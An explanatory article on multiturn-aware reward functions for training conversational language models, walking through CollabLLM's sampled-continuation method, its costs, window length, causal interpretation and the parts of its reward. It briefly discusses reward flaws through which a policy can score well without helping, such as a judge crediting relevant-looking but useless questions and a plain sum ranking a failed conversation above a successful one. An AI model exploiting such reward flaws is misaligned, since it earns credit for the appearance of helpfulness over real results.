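# Multiturn-aware reward functions: scoring a response by its effect on the rest of the conversation

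## What rewards for single replies miss

A multiturn-aware reward, used to train conversational language models, scores a response by how the rest of the conversation turns out. A program samples several possible continuations, grades the outcome of each, and averages the grades. Most training instead uses a next-turn reward, which grades the response on its own. The two scores often agree, but they differ when a user's request leaves something out, which is common.

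*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a Python function that tokenizes a text file (splits it into words and punctuation marks) with the NLTK library. The request specifies the function's name and its one parameter, but not which tokenizer to use, whether to keep capital letters, or how to handle errors. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, writes a complete function at once. Its code converts the text to lower case, strips the punctuation and removes stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"), although the user asked for none of this. The user later objects and the model revises the code, but the final version is still wrong. After training with multiturn-aware rewards, the same model first asks about the tokenizer, error handling and package installation, then writes a function that passes every test.

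### How a chat model learns from a reward

A turn is one user message and the assistant's response to it. People who train the assistant call it a policy because it gives each possible response a probability that depends on the conversation so far. Training shifts those probabilities towards responses that score well. The scores can come from people, usually through a second model trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They can also come from a program that runs tests on code, or from an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade a response or a whole conversation.

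Four training methods recur in this field. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on examples of good responses, making it more likely to write them. It uses no numerical reward during training, though a reward can be used to select the examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same conversation, one ranked above the other. It makes the higher-ranked response more probable relative to the lower-ranked one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference point.

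The other two are forms of reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates its own responses and is trained on their scores. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a second network estimates the expected reward, and a response becomes more probable if its reward exceeds that estimate and less probable if it falls short. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the second network (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*). Instead, the policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each response's reward with those of the rest of the group.

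All four methods work with whatever score or ranking the developer supplies, so if the tokenizer assistant has learned to guess, the score is the place to look for the cause.

A judge that grades the first response alone compares a full function with comments to a few questions. When Wu and colleagues had an LLM judge grade both for helpfulness, it scored the guessed function higher. Grading by tests doesn't help at this point either, because the guessed code fails and the questions contain no code, so both responses earn zero. Li and colleagues describe a related problem when only a correct solution earns a reward. The policy can earn that reward only by attempting a full solution, so it learns to attempt one at every turn, whether or not it has the information it needs. After they added a second reward for declining to answer while information was missing, the model's score on tasks whose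 details arrive over several turns rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

### A two-turn example

Later turns do not necessarily correct the problem, because the assistant may not lose points for a bad guess even when the user complains. The figures below are invented, for a two-turn conversation in which a judge grades each response on its own from 0 to 1.

| Assistant's strategy | Score, turn 1 | Score, turn 2 | Sum | Finished code does what the user wanted |
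|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, then repair | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 40% of the time |
| Ask, then write | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 90% of the time |

In the first row, the user complains about the missing stopwords, and the assistant removes the stopword filter. This response scores 0.8 because it addresses the complaint. The assistant leaves in the line that converts everything to lower case because the user hasn't mentioned it. Choosing the highest-scoring response at each turn leads to the first row, and so does choosing the row with the larger sum. Wu and colleagues make the same point about a longer task, writing an article, where an assistant can draft an introduction and a list of conclusions that are each good in isolation but don't belong together.

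Writing the code without asking is better when the user's wishes are easy to guess. Let *p* be the probability that the guess matches what the user wanted, and *r* the probability that the assistant repairs a wrong guess in the next turn. Guessing then succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.25, this gives the 40% in the table. Asking succeeds 90% of the time, but one might deduct 0.1 for the user's trouble in answering, which leaves 0.8. On these numbers, asking is better only when *p* is below about 0.73.

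The repair rate, *r*, matters just as much. If *r* rises to 0.8, guessing is at least as good as asking, whatever the value of *p*. So the case for looking ahead depends a good deal on how badly assistants recover from a wrong start.

### What models lose when a request arrives in pieces

The best-known evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025). The team split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, or "shards". For example, in a word problem about a man who renovates and sells a house, the first turn asks for his profit, and later turns give the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value. A user simulator, a language model that writes the user's messages, reveals at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that best fits the assistant's last response. For comparison, the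 same assistant also receives the original instruction in a single message. The team tested 15 models on around a hundred instructions for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries, API calls, school mathematics, captioning tables and summarizing documents. They ran each condition ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

Performance fell by 39% on average when the instruction arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, went from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Rewording the instruction explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list, kept 95.1% of their original performance. Harsh scoring doesn't explain it either, because models that received the pieces one at a time could attempt an answer at every turn and were scored on their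 best attempt.

Laban and colleagues use the ten repeated runs to measure aptitude, a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and unreliability, the distance between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, and the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. So the models can usually still solve the task, but whether they do depends on how the conversation goes, as it would if *r* were low. The team attributes the problem to four behaviors: the models attempt full answers too early and fill the gaps with assumptions, rely on their own earlier wrong attempts, neglect what the user wrote in the middle turns, and write too much. Telling the model at the start to expect an underspecified conversation improved results by about one percent.

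*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the second habit directly, which matters for any reward that tries to credit single responses. The researchers took finished conversations from the same setup, replaced one earlier assistant response with the word "Acknowledged", and replayed the user's recorded messages. The test covered 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the full instruction, and in 63.7% of them at least one replacement improved the final score. That figure overstates the effect, because each conversation offered several chances to improve and models' outputs vary even at the most deterministic setting. A stricter test, on 40 conversations with the small model Qwen3-14B, compared each edited replay with an unedited one and still found an average gain of 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most replacements changed nothing and some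 did harm. Blanking the assistant's entire history helped greatly with API calls but hurt with Python functions. A single response can evidently decide how a conversation ends, but which response does so varies, and a rule such as "the latest one matters most" does not identify it.

It is less certain how well these results apply to real users. Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test and think it understates the problem, because their simulated users never change their minds, misunderstand a term or give up. That is plausible, but the design also tends to overstate the problem in one way. An assistant that asks three good questions at once receives only one shard in return, while a cooperative person might answer all three. The tasks also have checkable answers, so the study doesn't show what happens in creative writing.

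The loss is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The September 2026 replay study also measured the basic gap, counting only the final answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. These are absolute differences, so they are not directly comparable with the 39%. Grok 4.5 scored best on complete instructions but had only the second-smallest gap. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, found that models underestimate how much information is missing and often stop asking questions too soon.

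Longer programming jobs show larger drops. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 75 tasks in two forms: once with all requirements up front, and once with a simulated developer who starts with a vague request, inspects the work and adds requirements along the way. Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks in the first form and 26.7% in the second. GPT 5.5 went from 48.0% to 24.7%. The weaker Sonnet 4.6 lost only 2.5 points, which is too small a difference to interpret with 75 tasks and one baseline run. Some of the loss also comes from the simulator, since about 12% of the failure labels mark a requirement that the simulated developer never mentioned.

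There is also evidence that current models recover rather well when the feedback is good. In *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user's complaints draw on tests that run after every turn. GPT-6-Astra solved 12.5% of 72 bug-fixing tasks in the first turn and 81.9% by the eighth, the highest final figure of eleven agents. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most in the first turn, 31.9%, and Claude Opus 5 led at most points in between. Some of the later gain is not repair, because 22 of the tasks contain a second bug that comes up only after the first. Still, GPT-6-Astra eventually solved roughly four in five of the tasks it had not solved in the first turn. In the terms of the two-turn example, *r* can be high over several turns if the user accurately reports what is broken. The user still has to go through those extra turns, and a reward that looks ahead can take them into account.

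Two more papers suggest that the weakness is not a fixed limit of the models. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a gap between what users express and what models take them to mean, and reduces it by having a second model rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), further training brought models to between 92 and 100% of their original single-message performance on mathematics problems given in pieces. The question of what to reward during such training predates current chatbots.

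### Hand-written rewards for simulated conversations

Dialogue researchers had worked on this problem for years. Jiwei Li's Stanford dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), lists faults of neural chat systems, including that they were optimized on single turns and could not handle the long-term success of a conversation. Li's remedy was reinforcement learning on simulated dialogues between two agents.

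Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, applied such training to tasks like finding a hotel. They first trained a dialogue system and a user simulator on about ten thousand recorded conversations, then let the two talk to each other and improved both by reinforcement learning. They tried two rewards. The first, common at the time, gave a reward at the end if the dialogue succeeded, minus a small penalty for each turn. The second scored every turn by hand-written rules. The system gained points for requesting a detail it had not yet requested, naming a suitable hotel, or correctly answering the user's questions about it, and lost points otherwise. Reinforcement learning raised the share of simulated dialogues that succeeded from 58.0% to 71.6% with the reward at the end, and to 73.0% with the rules for each turn.

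Looking past the single response already helped in 2021, at least in conversations with the simulator used in training. The difficulty was writing the reward. *WeaSuL* (Khandelwal, 2021) points out that a fixed penalty per turn can teach a system to end the conversation too early, and that people had to design states, actions and rewards anew for each domain. In a hotel search, only a few details matter, such as the part of town, and a rule can check whether the system has asked for them. Nobody can list the relevant details in advance for a personal essay, or for a function whose user has not yet thought about capital letters. *WeaSuL* replaced the hand-written rules with a learned reward based on relevance, coherence and flow. These properties apply to open conversation too, but a dialogue can have all three and still not give the user what they needed.

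By 2025, general language models could play the user in almost any task and grade the result. Wu, Galley and colleagues used them for both. In their method, one model continues the conversation as a user with a goal, and the conversation receives a score that combines a judge's grade, a measure of whether the user reached the goal, and a penalty for length. They defined a response's Multiturn-aware Reward as the expected value of this score over the conversations that could follow it.

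## Computing the reward from sampled continuations

Written as a formula, the definition is:

MR(*m* | *h*, *g*) = E[ *R*(*h*, *m*, *f* | *g*) ], with *f* drawn from *P*(*f* | *h*, *m*)

Here *m* is the response to be scored. The history, *h*, contains every earlier message, including the user's latest. The user's goal, *g*, is something the policy cannot see; for the tokenizer request, it is the full specification of the function. A continuation, *f*, is one possible version of the conversation after *m*, and *P* gives the probability of each version. *R* is the conversation-level reward, the combined score described above. E is the expected value, the average over all continuations weighted by their probabilities, and the vertical bar means "given".

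Most of the difficulty is in *P*, which depends on how the user would reply to *m*, how the assistant would answer that reply, and so on to the end of the conversation. Wu and colleagues leave the goal *g* out of their notation for *P*, but their simulated user reads the goal before writing each message, so the goal affects both the continuation and its grade.

### The procedure

Running each sampled continuation until the user is finished would be the obvious way to estimate the expected value, but that is expensive when every response in training needs a score. Wu and colleagues therefore cap the number of further turns at a window, *w*. The procedure can start at any point in a conversation and runs as follows:

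1. Fix the history *h*, and give the goal *g* to the user simulator.
2. Add the candidate response *m* to the history.
3. Let the user simulator write the next message. It can also end the conversation, if the user is satisfied or sees no hope of getting help.
4. Let the policy respond. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the conversation ends or *w* further turns have passed.
5. Grade the result with the conversation-level reward.
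6. Go back to the end of step 2 and sample another continuation, until there are enough.
7. Average the grades.

To compare two candidates, the program runs all seven steps for each with the same history and goal. Wu and colleagues use *w* = 2 and three continuations for all their tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user.

In the formula, *R* grades the whole conversation, including the history, but their implementation instructs the LLM judge to grade only what comes after the history, using the earlier messages as context. This is sensible because the earlier messages are the same for every candidate, so grading them wouldn't help tell the candidates apart.

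### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A user asks for the tokenizer function, and the policy produces two candidate responses, a complete function based on guesses and a short list of questions. The program samples three two-turn continuations of each response. A continuation earns 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if not, plus a judge's score between 0 and 1, minus 0.0005 for every token (a word or piece of a word). Wu and colleagues use the same per-token penalty for code and cap the total penalty at 1.

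| First response | Tests passed | Tokens | Penalty | Judge's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.3 | −0.30 |
| Answer at once | 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 1,400 | 0.70 | 0.3 | −0.40 |
| Ask first | 1 | 700 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 1.55 |
| Ask first | 1 | 800 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 1.50 |
| Ask first | 0 | 1,800 | 0.90 | 0.8 | −0.10 |

In the first row, the user complains about the missing stopwords and then about the lower-case text. The assistant rewrites the function twice, but the function still fails, and the reward is 0 − 0.60 + 0.3 = −0.30. In the fourth row, the user answers the questions, the assistant writes a function that works, and the reward is 1 − 0.35 + 0.9 = 1.55. In the last row, the user gives vague answers, and the assistant asks again, then writes a long function that fails.

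Answering at once has an average reward of 0.03 and asking first has an average of 0.98, a difference of 0.95. Of that difference, 0.33 comes from the higher success rate, 0.05 from shorter conversations, and 0.57 from the judge, which gives higher scores to an assistant that asks questions. A developer who looked only at the totals might attribute the whole difference to better code, but more than half of it would remain even if the answers had been useless.

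### How far to trust three samples

Each average comes from only three conversations, and their rewards vary a lot. The sample variance is 0.443 for answering at once and 0.881 for asking first. The standard error of the difference is therefore √((0.443 + 0.881) / 3), or about 0.66, which is roughly how far such an estimate tends to lie from the true value. The lead of 0.95 is less than 1.5 times the standard error.

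If the true lead were 0.95 and the errors were normally distributed, a fresh set of six conversations would put the two responses in the wrong order about 8% of the time. If the true lead were 0.3, this would happen about one time in three. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, or twelve continuations for each candidate.

Real rewards are probably less noisy than these. In Wu and colleagues' training data for programming, the higher-ranked responses had an average reward of 0.494 and the lower-ranked ones 0.207, a gap of 0.29. Because the program ranks responses by the same noisy estimates, even two equally good responses would show some gap, averaging about 0.8 times the standard error. A gap of 0.29 thus suggests a typical standard error of at most 0.36. But noise could account for a good part of the gap, and we can't tell how much from the published averages. One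 could find out by scoring about a hundred pairs twice, with fresh continuations the second time, and counting how often the order flips.

The effect of ranking two responses in the wrong order depends on how the developer uses the ranking. In DPO, a reversed pair stays in the dataset and trains the model to prefer the worse response. Over thousands of pairs, the correct order is still more common than the reversed one, so this noise slows learning without necessarily sending it in the wrong direction.

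However, extra continuations can't remove luck in the choice of goal, because all the continuations of a response share one *g*. If this user happens to want lower-case text without stopwords, the guessed function does well in every continuation and earns a high reward. That reward is accurate for this user, but it is weak evidence of how well the function would suit the next user who types the same request. Only training on many goals evens this out. Ideally, some of the conversations would begin with nearly identical requests and then diverge, as those of real users do. If each request in a dataset comes with a single goal, the policy may instead learn to guess what the dataset's author usually had in mind.

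### What it costs

With *w* = 2, a continuation contains two user messages and two responses. Scoring a candidate with three continuations therefore requires 12 generated messages and three gradings, whereas a next-turn reward requires one grading and no further messages. In GRPO, a group of eight responses to one prompt would need 96 messages and 24 gradings to compute its rewards.

Wu and colleagues' programming data contains 500 conversations with 2,627 turns. If the program scored just two candidates at each turn, it had to grade nearly 16,000 continuations, some of which will have ended early, and generate up to 63,000 messages. Separate continuations can run at the same time on different machines, but the messages within each one must be generated in order because each responds to the last. Taking more samples therefore requires more hardware, while a longer window means a longer wait.

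Computing demands also limit related methods. *MUSIC* (2025), which trains reward models to judge multi-turn conversations, kept its simulated conversations to five turns. When it used these models to choose among sampled responses, it compared only three. The paper cites computing resources and the amount of text a model can process at once as the reasons.

### What counts as a turn

Papers and programs count turns differently, so reproducing these results requires knowing what "two further turns" means. CollabLLM counts full turns, so the scored response completes the current turn and the window begins with the user's next message.

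The public implementation for verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models, counts user and assistant turns separately. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the program samples a set number of conversations for up to `max_user_turns` additional turns, applies the reward functions to each and averages the results. A second setting, `max_assistant_turns`, limits the assistant's messages. This matches the procedure above if both limits allow the same number of complete turns. The *Recipe* names Shirley Wu as one of the two people behind the implementation.

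The difference matters most at the end of a continuation. If the assistant asks which tokenizer to use but has already reached its limit when the user answers, the conversation stops before the assistant can act on the answer, and asking looks like wasted effort. The same thing happens if the program counts the scored response towards the assistant's limit and the developer has not allowed for it. The developer can check quickly by printing one complete continuation before training.

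The recipe also differs from the paper in its token penalty. Its mathematics example uses 0.0001 per token, a fifth of the value that Wu and colleagues report for that task, so running it unchanged penalizes the assistant less for long conversations.

### How far ahead to look

Wu and colleagues compared three windows, *w* = 1, 2 and 3, with three rewards that don't look ahead. The first was an LLM judge's grade for the helpfulness of the response, and the second was the task score alone. The third combined the task score with efficiency and interactivity, as the full reward does, but scored the response without any continuation, which amounts to *w* = 0. They trained a model with each of the six rewards and tested it on document editing, where the simulated user has a published article in mind and the score measures how closely the final text resembles it.

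Looking ahead did better on resemblance, length and interactivity, and longer windows generally did better than shorter ones. Wu and colleagues chose *w* = 2 as a compromise between these gains and the extra computation. The gains in the task itself were small, with all six models scoring between 0.36 and 0.38 for resemblance on a scale from 0 to 1. The models differed more in length, from about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per conversation, and in interactivity, from somewhat above 0.5 to about 0.7. This is decent evidence that looking ahead makes conversations shorter and more engaging, on one task and with simulated users. It is weak evidence that looking ahead improves the documents, and even weaker evidence for choosing two turns over one or three.

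The tokenizer example shows the window's effect more directly. Wu and colleagues applied all six rewards to the two responses, the guessed function and the questions. The helpfulness grade favored the guess, and the task score gave both zero. The combined reward with *w* = 0 slightly favored the questions. With a window, the questions scored far higher than the guess, especially at *w* = 2 and *w* = 3, because the user's answers and the working function fell within the part of the conversation that the program graded.

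The slight preference at *w* = 0 reflects a short response and a judge whose instructions give high marks for asking relevant questions. It can't reflect anything the assistant learned by asking, because nobody has answered the questions yet. Some of the lead at *w* = 2 presumably comes from the same sources, as in the invented example. A developer can measure how much by scoring the same responses with *w* = 0 and subtracting.

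The definition doesn't favor questions in themselves. Wu and colleagues contrast Twenty Questions, where answering early defeats the purpose of the game, with most real tasks, where an assistant that keeps asking questions makes no progress towards the goal. The window has to be long enough to include a question's benefits as well as its drawbacks.

A short window misses a response's later effects. If the assistant needs three rounds of questions before it can write anything useful, a window of two turns ends before there is any code to test, so the first round gets no credit for goal completion even though asking was sensible. The window also misses delayed harm, such as when a draft pleases the user for two turns but turns out in the fifth to have an unworkable structure. Conversations in CollabLLM's training data averaged about five turns. A window of two reaches only the third turn from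 the first response, but it usually reaches the end of the conversation from the third response onward.

One might then expect a longer window always to be better if money were no object. The two-turn example from the previous section suggests otherwise. There, a guess was right 20% of the time, asking first led to correct code 90% of the time, and the assistant repaired faulty code with a probability of 25% per turn. Letting the conversation run on at the same repair rate gives these success rates, averaged over users with different wishes:

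| Window | Guess first | Ask first | Lead of asking | Continuations needed per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | −20 points | – |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 50 points | 5 |
| 2 | 55% | 93% | 38 points | 9 |
| 3 | 66% | 94% | 28 points | 14 |
| 10 | 95% | 99% | 4 points | about 140 |

The last column gives the number of samples at which the lead is twice its standard error. As the window grows, the assistant has more chances to repair the wrong guess, so the final outcome depends less on the first response. After ten turns nearly every conversation succeeds, and it takes about 140 continuations of each response to tell which was better. The two responses still differ in how much trouble the user has reaching that success, but only the length penalty measures this. The penalty becomes noisier with a longer window, because each extra turn is another chance for the user to change direction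 or for the assistant to write a very long reply. Any unrealistic habit of the simulated user also has more turns in which to affect the result.

In this example the best window is one turn, because a single question is enough. A task that needs several rounds of questions would need a longer window. It seems reasonable to start with CollabLLM's value of two and adjust *w* to match how many turns it takes for the effects of a typical response to appear.

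Some outcomes come too late for any window to capture. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) discusses systems whose main goal can be judged only after weeks, such as a streaming service that wants customers to renew their subscriptions, or a tutoring chatbot whose students should still know the material later. A program can simulate the rest of a lesson, but an exam a month later is harder to simulate. Data on such outcomes is scarce, and the outcomes are hard to trace to a single response. Rastogi and colleagues use the plentiful short-term feedback to train a small family of reasonable policies, and the scarce long-term feedback only to choose among them. In a numerical example where short-term data determines 49 of 50 parameters, this reduces the long-term data needed by about 98%. A multiturn-aware reward could supply the short-term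 part of such a scheme, though Rastogi and colleagues did not test that combination.

### A familiar quantity from reinforcement learning

This procedure estimates what reinforcement learning has long called the action value, usually written *Q*. It is the expected reward after taking a particular action in a particular situation and following a given policy from then on. In a conversation, the situation is the history together with the user's goal, the action is the response, and the reward comes once, at the end. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes CollabLLM as ordinary PPO with forward sampling to estimate the reward. The new part was mainly the use of language models to simulate the user and grade the result, which made it practical to estimate action values for open-ended conversation.

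An action value depends on both the response and the policy that continues the conversation, so using a different model to write the continuations can distort the reward. In CollabLLM's pre-generated training data, GPT-4o wrote the assistant's messages, but the model trained on them was the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o is probably better at repairing a wrong guess. If it succeeds 80% of the time and the smaller model succeeds 25% of the time, then guessing leads to correct code after one further turn in 84% of cases instead of 40%, which is almost as good as asking. The reward would then overestimate the value of guessing for the smaller model. Training in which the policy writes its own continuations avoids this problem, but the scores go out of date as the policy changes, so the program has to keep sampling.

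Because the window limits how far the simulation runs, the reward is a truncated action value. When reinforcement learning methods stop a simulation early, they commonly add an estimate, from a second trained network, of the reward still to come. CollabLLM adds no such estimate and scores only the conversation up to the end of the window. An estimate could give credit to an assistant that has asked the right questions but not yet written the code. It would also require training another model, and Wu and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no additional reward model. Omitting the estimate seems reasonable for conversations of about five turns, but it may not be for longer projects.

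### Whether the reward is causal

Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that their reward measures the causal effect of a response on the rest of the conversation. By contrast, they argue, methods that assign a conversation's outcome to its responses after it ends are "fundamentally correlational", because these methods capture which responses tend to occur in successful conversations without modeling what each response causes.

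The paper's claim about its own reward is right, but the derivation is wrong. It refers to front-door adjustment, a statistical technique for estimating an action's effect on an outcome when an unmeasured factor influences both. The technique works when the action affects the outcome only through a measurable intermediate variable. It combines an estimate of the action's effect on that variable with an estimate of the variable's effect on the outcome, averaged over the different actions. The paper's equation is a plain conditional expectation, the average final reward of conversations that share a given history, with no intermediate variable and no average over actions. As printed, it also doesn't condition on the response, so it would give the same number for the questions and for the guessed function. The definition of the reward does include the response, so the error affects the argument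 but not the program.

The reward has a causal meaning because the program runs an experiment. It inserts the response itself, restarts the conversation from an identical history each time, and compares the results, so there is no hidden factor to correct for. Li, Li and colleagues used the same logic in their replay study when they replaced an earlier response with "Acknowledged" and reran the conversation. The effect is the difference between the rewards of two responses, so a single reward does not measure it. Because the users are simulated, even a flawless experiment can give the wrong answer about people if they would have replied differently.

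The other half of the claim, that whole-conversation methods are correlational, is true of some of them. In an invented set of 200 recorded conversations, half have easy requests and half have hard ones. Asking a question raises the chance of success from 80% to 90% for easy requests and from 30% to 40% for hard ones, but the assistants asked in 10 of the easy conversations and 90 of the hard ones. As a result, 45% of the conversations with a question succeeded, against 75% of those without, and a method that imitates successful conversations would learn not to ask. Comparing conversations of equal difficulty solves the problem if the transcripts show which requests were hard, but there may be no solution if the assistants were people who knew something that isn't in the transcripts.

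Matters are different when the policy generates the conversations itself during training, as in standard reinforcement learning. The policy sees only the history, and it draws its response at random from the probabilities it assigns given that history. Nothing else can influence the choice, so two conversations with the same history and different responses amount to a randomized trial. The mathematics agrees. In the basic method, the update for a response is the final reward multiplied by the direction that makes the response more probable:

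*R* × ∇ log π(*m* | *h*)

Here π(*m* | *h*) is the probability that the policy gives to *m*, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the model's parameters. Once *m* is chosen, this direction is fixed and only *R* varies with what happens next. The average of *R* over everything that can happen after *m* is by definition the action value of *m*. The whole-conversation reward is therefore an unbiased estimate of a perfect, untruncated multiturn-aware reward, and on average it moves the policy in exactly the same direction.

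A reward based on a single conversation's outcome is much noisier, because it also depends on luck in every other turn. An excellent question in the first turn gets a reward of zero if the assistant makes a typing error in the fifth. Averaging several continuations from the same point removes some of this luck, which is the main advantage of the multiturn-aware reward. Its disadvantage is the bias that comes from cutting conversations short.

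Whether sampling continuations is worthwhile depends on the computing budget. A conversation of five turns takes 10 messages and gives one noisy signal for all five responses. Adding three continuations of two turns for every response takes up to 60 more. The same 70 messages would be enough for seven complete conversations, each with its own outcome. Wu and colleagues compared their reward with rewards for single responses, but not with a whole-conversation reward on an equal budget. They classify a 2024 multi-turn method by Shani and others as lacking a causal reward, but this classification doesn't test which reward works better.

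*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) still uses the simpler approach of computing one reward for the complete conversation. The reward is the task score minus a small penalty for the user's effort. The assistant predicts how the user will react to a draft and revises it before sending, but neither the predictions nor the improvements between drafts are rewarded separately. The assistant looks ahead while writing the response, and the reward is computed only after the conversation ends.

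## Scoring goal completion, efficiency and engagement

Wu and colleagues define the conversation-level reward, *R*, as a plain sum of three parts:

*R*(*c* | *g*) = *S*(Extract(*c*), *y*) − min(λ × tokens(*c*), 1) + *J*(*c*)

Here *c* is a whole conversation and *y* is a reference solution for the user's goal, *g*. Extract picks out the assistant's final answer, and *S* measures how well it matches *y*. The middle term is a penalty for length, with λ as the weight on each token. *J* is the interactivity score, an LLM judge's grade from 0 to 1 for how engaged and inquiring the assistant was.

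### Goal completion

For documents, *S* is BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many of a text's words and short phrases also occur in a reference text, here a single article from the website Medium. Two people could write equally good articles from the same notes and share few phrases, so a document can satisfy its user and still get a low score. Conversely, inserting "not" into the main claim of a near-copy reverses the claim's meaning but barely lowers the score. Wu and colleagues' best model raised BLEU from 32.2 to 38.5 out of 100, and it is hard to know whether a reader would notice the difference.

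Code is easier to grade because tests can check what a program does, but they cover only the cases their author thought of. If no test file contains a capital letter, a function that converts everything to lower case passes even if the user wanted to keep the capitals.

A bigger practical problem is that most of the programs fail. Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate was 9.3% before training and about 13% after. If each continuation succeeds 13% of the time, all six continuations in a comparison of two responses fail 43% of the time, and more often if some tasks are much harder than others. Both responses then score zero on goal completion, so only length and the judge's grade decide which ranks higher. Giving credit for the fraction of tests passed would break some of these ties.

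For mathematics, an LLM judge checks the last answer in the conversation against the correct one. A correct answer reached through a faulty derivation gets full marks. So does one that the user doesn't understand, which matters if the user is a student.

### Efficiency

The length penalty grows with every token until it reaches 1 at 1/λ tokens. For code and mathematics, λ is 0.0005, so the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. For documents, λ is 0.0001, so it stops growing at 10,000. Wu and colleagues chose the smaller value for documents because document lengths vary so much that the penalty would often reach 1 with a larger λ.

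Past the limit, additional text does not increase the penalty. This particularly affects the mathematics task, where the untrained model wrote an average of 3,400 tokens per conversation and the best trained model 2,370. If the penalty covers the whole conversation, as the formula implies, conversations of either length get the full penalty of 1, so writing a thousand fewer tokens does not improve the reward. The penalty may instead cover only the scored response and the two turns after it, but three turns out of about five is still roughly 2,000 tokens for the untrained model, which is at the limit. The trained models did write less, so presumably many continuations were short enough for their length to change the penalty.

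At the lower rate in verl's mathematics example, the penalty is 0.34 for 3,400 tokens and 0.24 for 2,370, so shortening a long conversation still improves the score. The lower rate seems the better choice for the task.

Tokens are also a crude measure of effort. A user can skim 500 tokens of code in seconds and then spend five minutes on a one-line question about error handling. Users also differ in patience. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) handles this by telling the agent its budget in tokens, tool calls or steps. The paper compares rewards that use success as a gate, rewards that subtract a continuous cost, and penalties for overspending. The best increased success within the budget compared with training on the task alone, but none was best on every criterion.

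### Engagement

The interactivity score is meant to capture what the other two parts miss, such as whether the assistant asked about the right things. It also gives some credit to a good question when the window ends before the assistant can use the answer. However, the judge can give the same credit to a question that looks relevant but doesn't help. *CollabBench* (2026), which trains agents to work with different kinds of partner, has a similar problem because it rewards communication directly. It also judges the messages' quality, so an agent cannot gain much by sending many empty ones.

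### Why a plain sum can be lopsided

Each of the three parts covers a range of 1, but they don't influence rankings equally. A part affects the ranking of two responses only through the difference between their scores on that part, and some parts vary much more than others. The table below converts Wu and colleagues' test results into units of reward and shows how much each part changed between the untrained model and the one trained with online DPO, in which the policy generates fresh responses during training. The length penalty is for a conversation of average length.

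| Task | Goal completion | Efficiency | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.46 |
| Code | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.30 |
| Mathematics | +0.06 | 0 | +0.16 |

Interactivity makes up between 63% and 83% of the total gain. These test averages show that it was the easiest part to increase, though they aren't direct evidence of what drove the training.

The judge's grade can also have little effect on the ranking. In the pre-generated training data for documents, the rewards had a standard deviation of only about 0.1. The judge grades on a three-point scale, so raising one continuation by one grade would raise the average of three by about 0.17. The judge therefore probably gave most of these responses the same grade, and small differences in BLEU and length decided the ranking. A developer can't predict from the formula alone which part will dominate.

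A plain sum can rank failure above success. For example, a coding conversation that fails in 400 tokens but gets a perfect grade from the judge has a reward of 0 − 0.2 + 1 = 0.8, while one that succeeds in 1,200 tokens with a grade of 0.3 has a reward of 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) avoids this by setting the lowest reward for a correct answer above the highest reward for a wrong one. In CollabLLM's formula, the token penalty and the judge's grade can together shift the reward by at most 2, so giving goal completion any weight above 2 would rank every successful conversation above every failed one. When rewards are averaged over three continuations, the weight would have to exceed 6, because one extra success adds only a third of the weight to the average.

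Another approach is to rescale each part before adding them. GRPO usually adds the parts first and then standardizes the sum within each group of responses. As *Decomposer* (2026) explains, the part with the highest variance can then dominate even if the others have substantial weights. A variant called GDPO standardizes each part *k* separately:

*A* = Σ *w*ₖ (*r*ₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

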